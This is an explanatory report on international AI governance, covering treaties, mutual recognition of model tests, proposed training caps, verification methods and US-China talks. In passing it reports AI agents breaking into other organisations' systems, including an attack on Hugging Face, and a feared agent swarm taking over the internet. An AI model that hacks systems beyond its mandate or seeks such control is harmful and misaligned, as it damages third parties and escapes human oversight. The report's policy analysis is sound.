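The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the treaty exempts national security. So although the treaty is legally binding, it does little to control how a frontier developer trains or tests a model. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues point out that five were Latin American and the other six were rich, with none from Africa,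 South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final.

Almost every government belongs to the UN. Its scientific panel of 40 experts is supposed to assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year to discuss safety, the needs of developing countries and how national rules can work together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a discussion dominated by the technological gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else. A government that mainly wants access to AI may have little interest in a forum that discusses only how to restrain it.

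China has made access to AI a large part of its diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and Chinese officials have promised to help developing countries with technology and training. The Next Web contrasts this with the G7, which did not consult poorer countries about its plan for "trusted partners". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the same rivalry at the meetings of mid-2026. If each superpower builds its own group, developers might have to satisfy two sets of tests, and neither side would have much reason to trust the other's results.

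### How far national rules already match

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer for rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. These four areas cover most of Burnham's proposal. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in three or more areas, and eleven have at least one in all four. Only five have more than one provision in every area.

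Governments thus broadly agree on what to regulate, but few have imposed binding duties. Three-quarters of the binding laws do not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the responsible authorities received their powers before governments began to regulate general-purpose models, so incident reports often go through channels designed for banking or data protection. Prohibitions cover uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for misuse before they can act.

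Many of these governments could therefore sign the Compact easily but would find it harder to carry out. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close some gaps at home without waiting for a global agreement on which abilities to prohibit. Twenty governments could start by adopting the same incident form and definition of a serious incident. Each would still collect reports under its own law, but an official in Chile could compare a report with one from Japan.

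### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of another's tests instead of repeating them. Members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, have done this for chemical safety studies since 1981, if the laboratory followed agreed methods and standards. The AI Act allows something similar for high-risk products if the EU has an agreement with the tester's country, but it has no equivalent for frontier models.

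If the network's ten members each tested every new frontier model, a developer would have to support ten teams, most of them small. With mutual recognition, one or two well-equipped institutes could test each model for all ten. Canada and Kenya would gain the most because they cannot afford to test every model themselves.

The institutes would first need common measures. Suppose two countries restrict any model that can complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 40 percent chance of completing any task on each attempt. One institute allows a single attempt per task, and the model completes about 40 percent of them. The other allows three independent attempts and counts a task as complete if any of them succeeds, so the expected score is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. The model would be restricted in the second country but not the first, although neither institute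 made a mistake. Agreed scoring rules or a requirement to report the result of every attempt would prevent this.

Testers also need secure access to the right version of the model, sometimes without its usual filters. They must know that customers will get the version they tested, because a developer can change its safeguards quickly. The other countries do not need access to the model, which reduces the risk of theft, but they have to trust the institute that tested it. The American government would also have to agree. In September 2026 it asked developers to withhold models from Britain, and any country that relied on British tests would have lost those tests too.

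Confidentiality is harder because a government may want to see the evidence behind a result before relying on it. Institutes could publish a summary and give partner governments the details under an agreement that protects trade secrets and dangerous information, much as the Commission can under the AI Act. Developers will probably share less information if they expect ten governments to see it instead of one.

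Even with all this in place, countries would recognise only each other's measurements, and each would still decide for itself which models to allow. Britain and Japan could agree that a model completed 78 percent of the tasks and still disagree about whether to allow it. Developers might also take their models to the least demanding institute. The other institutes could guard against this by occasionally repeating a test, but if they rejected a partner's results too often, they would be back to testing everything themselves.

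### The missing countries

The network includes neither China nor many developing countries, and its most powerful member has skipped two of the three joint tests. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that rich countries and their companies shape international rules in ways that sideline everyone else's priorities. They contrast this with the African Union's 2024 strategy, whose list of risks includes environmental damage and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. An institute that tests models for hacking ability is unlikely to give either risk high priority.

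Supporters of voluntary cooperation can reply that governments need shared methods before they can agree on binding rules. A treaty that prohibits models above a certain level of hacking ability would not work if its members measured that ability differently. A small group can develop a test faster than 193 governments, and China can use the network's published guide without joining. The network also still has access to American methods, even though the United States was absent from two exercises, because the guide draws heavily on work by the US standards agency.

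This reply deals better with China's absence than with the absence of poorer countries. Whoever designs the tests decides which harms count, and later members may find those choices hard to reverse. Wider membership would probably also improve the methods, since Kenya's staff brought language skills and fraud scenarios to the joint tests that the richer institutes lacked. Richer members could fund more teams like Kenya's for a small fraction of what they spend on testing frontier models.

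Having shared methods also does not mean that governments will use them. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will be possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. If that is right, the network's most important work may be to have tests and working relationships ready in case governments suddenly want them. The 2026 break-ins also crossed borders, but the G20 still agreed to nothing beyond voluntary cooperation.

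## A verified agreement on frontier AI: what binding cooperation would need

The G20's voluntary approach lets a government recommend caution while its own developers race. In a binding agreement, governments would accept limits on what their developers may train, and each would have some way to check that the others comply. Nobody has negotiated such an agreement for frontier AI, but researchers have drafted detailed plans. In 2026, leaders of several AI companies said publicly that the world might need to slow AI development and that companies would struggle to do so alone.

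### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The two main reasons he gave were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

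The median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, was that this gains two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay affects only one stage of development, so Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

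Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, even if it postpones dangerous models by only days.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such waits would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The delay is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

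| Measure | What it postpones | Median or modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
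| Wait 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

All these estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But they make it doubtful that one company can gain much time by pausing a single step.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused frontier AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

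### What companies and their staff ask of governments

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

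The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI took a similar position as a company, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. A developer can support such a statement without giving up any revenue. But the statement also explains that the signatories turned to government because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

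Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposes three steps, each of which needs something from governments:

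- Developers give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

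Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is mostly about American law. He calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and limits on the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. His further conditions are that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

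Critics object to the size of the proposed slowdown and to who proposed it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason for public authorities to set the pace, but it does not show that the pace is safe.

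Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei concerns China. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, and mentions international coordination only sparingly in the second essay. Lifland expects that reducing the risks this far will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The lead is too short even for the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain in the first essay, since the second puts it at 6 to 12 months at most over Chinese models in ordinary circumstances. The United States would therefore need either a longer lead, which Amodei wants to secure through chip controls, or Chinese restraint.

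The AI Futures Project prefers an agreement. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

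### Why both sides might race anyway

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race to build more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers are invented, and each country prefers higher ones.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 60 |
| A races | A gets 60, B gets 10 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by racing, and B faces the same choice. If both race, each gets 20 instead of the 50 each would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

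An agreement can hold if each country expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. In this example, a country gets 50 if both hold back, 60 if it secretly races while the other holds back, and 20 if the other finds out and starts racing too. With a chance *p* of getting caught, cheating is worth 60 − 40*p* on average, which is less than 50 only if *p* is greater than one quarter. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without finding every hidden project. Sanctions that raised the loss from getting caught from 40 to 80 would lower the required chance to just above one in eight.

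But the other country has to discover cheating while it can still respond. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. Over six months, their total chance is about 26 percent, just enough to deter cheating. If the project gains a decisive advantage after five months, the chance is only 23 percent, too low to deter it. Faster AI research would make deterrence harder. If a project needed only three months, inspectors would need a monthly chance of more than 9 percent to deter it.

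The problem is easier to solve if unsafe AI harms the country that builds it. Suppose any racing creates a risk of disaster, with an average loss of 15 for each country. Racing alone is then worth 45, less than the 50 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to cheat as long as it expects the other to hold back. But if it expects the other to race, it gets 5 by racing and −5 by holding back, so mistrust can still start a race that neither wants. Inspectors would mainly have to reassure each government that the other is holding back, which is easier than catching one that is determined to cheat.

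The danger of AI will restrain leaders only if they believe in it. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping has said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). A leader who expects AI to be safe will go by the first set of numbers, even if the second is correct.

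### Certifying national regulators

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an agreement under which governments keep making and enforcing their own laws. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or individual models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced civilian AI.
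2. Each government puts the standards into national law and enforces them on its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country meets the standards and grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs.

Countries might have to apply both trade restrictions to keep their certificates. Otherwise, one member could profit by trading with the countries the others shut out.

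International aviation offers a precedent. The United States does not let an airline start new flights to its airports if the airline's home regulator falls short of international safety standards. This gives the airline a reason to lobby its government for better oversight. A software exporter would have the same reason to lobby its own government under the AI scheme.

The scheme would combine its members' power over access to their markets. If meeting the standards costs a country 20 a year and its exports of AI products to certified countries bring in 50, it will want the certificate, but it will stay out if only a few small countries have joined and those exports are worth 10. The scheme therefore needs some large economies from the start.

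The trade restrictions would be hard to apply to many products. A customs officer can identify a chip, but can't tell whether a car's engineers used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Governments could block hosted models more easily, but there may be no sale to stop once a developer has published a model's weights.

The scheme would also be weakest against the countries that matter most. If the United States refused to join, members would have to stop buying American AI, on which many of their hospitals and companies depend. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so military projects would remain outside it. A certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator behind it. An auditor who examined only laws and procedures could miss the most dangerous work, such as the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins.

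### A cap on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Their proposed agreement would go much further than certification. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and the two countries would initially run its executive council.

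The draft sets two thresholds. The last column below shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group the draft allows outside monitored sites, would take to reach the top of each range. These times assume the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed.

| Training computation | Rule | Time needed with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² calculations | No approval or monitoring | 9 days |
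| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training | About 2.5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Not applicable |

The cap is very low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, used about four times as much computation, and GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 940 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what amount is dangerous, but negotiators could change the cap. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

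To enforce the cap, governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, data on power use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

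A cap on computation alone would not limit AI capabilities for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods.

Members would first respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could take other steps to disrupt or slow the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions over arms control, which have included sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programs. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

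The restrictions could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and strong protection against misuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments were not ready for such an agreement in 2025 and suggest working toward it in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures.

The draft mainly controls training, and AI progress since then has made that a problem. Scher and colleagues warned that if anyone built an AI that could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models. That would require more intrusive monitoring. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that progress had sped up mainly because AI was playing a growing role in building new models. An agreement signed now might therefore have to restrict everyday work that companies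 do with their existing models.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

Each method of verification has a different weakness, so inspectors would need several at once.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | How a cheater might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Where new chips go | Smuggle chips, or hide ones bought earlier |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Spread the work over small sites |
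| Inspectors at data centres | How many chips are there and what they do | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Evaluators inside companies | How a developer trains and tests its models | Move the work to a unit they cannot enter |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and new methods | Threaten staff, or employ very few |

Inspectors can track new chips more easily than most goods, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. Existing chips are harder to find, especially those smuggled into China, because their owners have good reason not to declare them. An agreement would probably have to let owners register smuggled chips without punishment. The United States might resist this because it would reward companies that broke its export rules.

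Large data centres are hard to hide because of their electricity use, but smaller ones could go unnoticed. A data centre with 50,000 H100s, running at the same 40 percent of maximum speed, would need about nine months to match GPT-6 Astra's estimated training computation. The chips alone would use around 35 megawatts, enough to show up in an electricity company's records. A developer with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's cap in about two weeks, and those chips would use around 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as a home electric car charger.

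Negotiators would face a trade-off in setting the cap. They could verify a high cap with fairly ordinary evidence, but developers could train dangerous models beneath it. A low cap would leave a larger safety margin but require inspectors to find sites the size of a small office. A cheater could also link many such sites over the internet. Slow connections would limit this, but nobody can be sure by how much.

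Even at a known site, inspectors may struggle to tell whether chips are training a model or running one for customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and the developer adjusts the model based on their quality. Much of that work resembles answering customers' queries. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to report what they are doing, but in 2025 they described remote checks as immature and probably evadable. For now, they would rely on inspectors with physical access.

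Evaluators inside companies could see more, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and Amodei says the White House Accord advocates similar steps for other companies. But China is unlikely to trust evaluators whom an American company has invited. Each country could send its own inspectors instead, but Chinese inspectors at Anthropic could learn how to build better models, and so could American inspectors at DeepSeek.

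Employees may be the best source of information about secret research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to keep track of. But someone who reports a secret state project may face prison, especially in an authoritarian country. And as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report it.

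Better algorithms are the hardest thing to monitor, because inspectors can count chips but have no reliable way to detect an idea that a few researchers keep to themselves. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, it would be 27 times lower, and sixteen H100s could train in about a month an equally capable model that would have taken them 2.5 years at the start. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by an estimated factor of seven, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

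Verification in 2026 could probably support a limit on very large training runs, provided both countries let inspectors in. It could not yet support a ban that had to last for decades and catch every small site. A government could start with this limit while developing better verification methods, though it would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

### Objections and replies

Sovereignty is a problem even for governments that want a slowdown. Under MIRI's draft agreement, two superpowers would initially make the decisions, and other countries would join under rules they had little part in writing. A treaty does not normally bind countries that have not signed it, so sanctions or sabotage against them would be especially contentious.

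Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that a small council can act faster. They would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, which gives smaller countries some reason to join but no vote. Trager and colleagues' scheme respects smaller countries' authority more, because each country would write and enforce its own rules, but it protects them less against a superpower that refuses to take part.

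An agreement could also entrench today's leaders. If governments adopted MIRI's cap now, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and no newcomer could lawfully train a model to match it. Even a milder licensing system would favor companies that already have lawyers and safety teams. Scher and colleagues would not require approval for small training runs, which protects universities and start-ups but does not let them compete at the frontier. Governments could limit the leaders' profits through competition law or price controls. An agreement that slowed all developers but still let them overtake one another would also do less harm to competition.

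A government that tracks chips, inspects computers and keeps lists of researchers could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but consider the alternative worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could gain unmatched power. Their argument depends on superintelligence being both close and controllable, whereas the monitoring would begin at once. Their proposed safeguards, such as narrow powers and joint control by several governments, would help even if superintelligence is distant or uncontrollable. Inspectors should also record how chips are used without reading customers' conversations, as far as the technology allows.

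Many people doubt that the danger justifies these measures. A long halt would delay medicines and other benefits. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Others would rather build defences and let society adapt. Scher and colleagues answer that defences may come too late against some threats, such as engineered diseases, and that no other industry would accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

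That percentage comes from expert opinion. In one 2023 survey, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI surpassed people at every task. The experts have never seen such a system, so the figure is much less reliable than a failure rate for aircraft or reactors. It is still high enough to justify preparing. Governments can develop verification tools, as the 1,386 employees requested, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, but a ban lasting decades would need stronger evidence.

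### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI but have not negotiated any limits. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the discussion.

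Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an agreement to set up the alert channel and hold regular talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls them an AI dialogue and otherwise describes much the same arrangement. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

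Bessent described the next steps on 10 November, before the leaders' planned meeting in Shenzhen. The US and Chinese governments expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

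An alert channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, as such agents have done to several Western companies, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Washington could call promptly to explain what had happened, but China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, because the channel would give it no way to check.

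In mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They could settle both questions, agree on what counts as a serious incident and rehearse their response to a hypothetical one without revealing how they build their models. MIRI's staged plan starts with such confidence-building. Later stages would require each country to declare its large data centres and admit the other's inspectors, which neither has offered to do.
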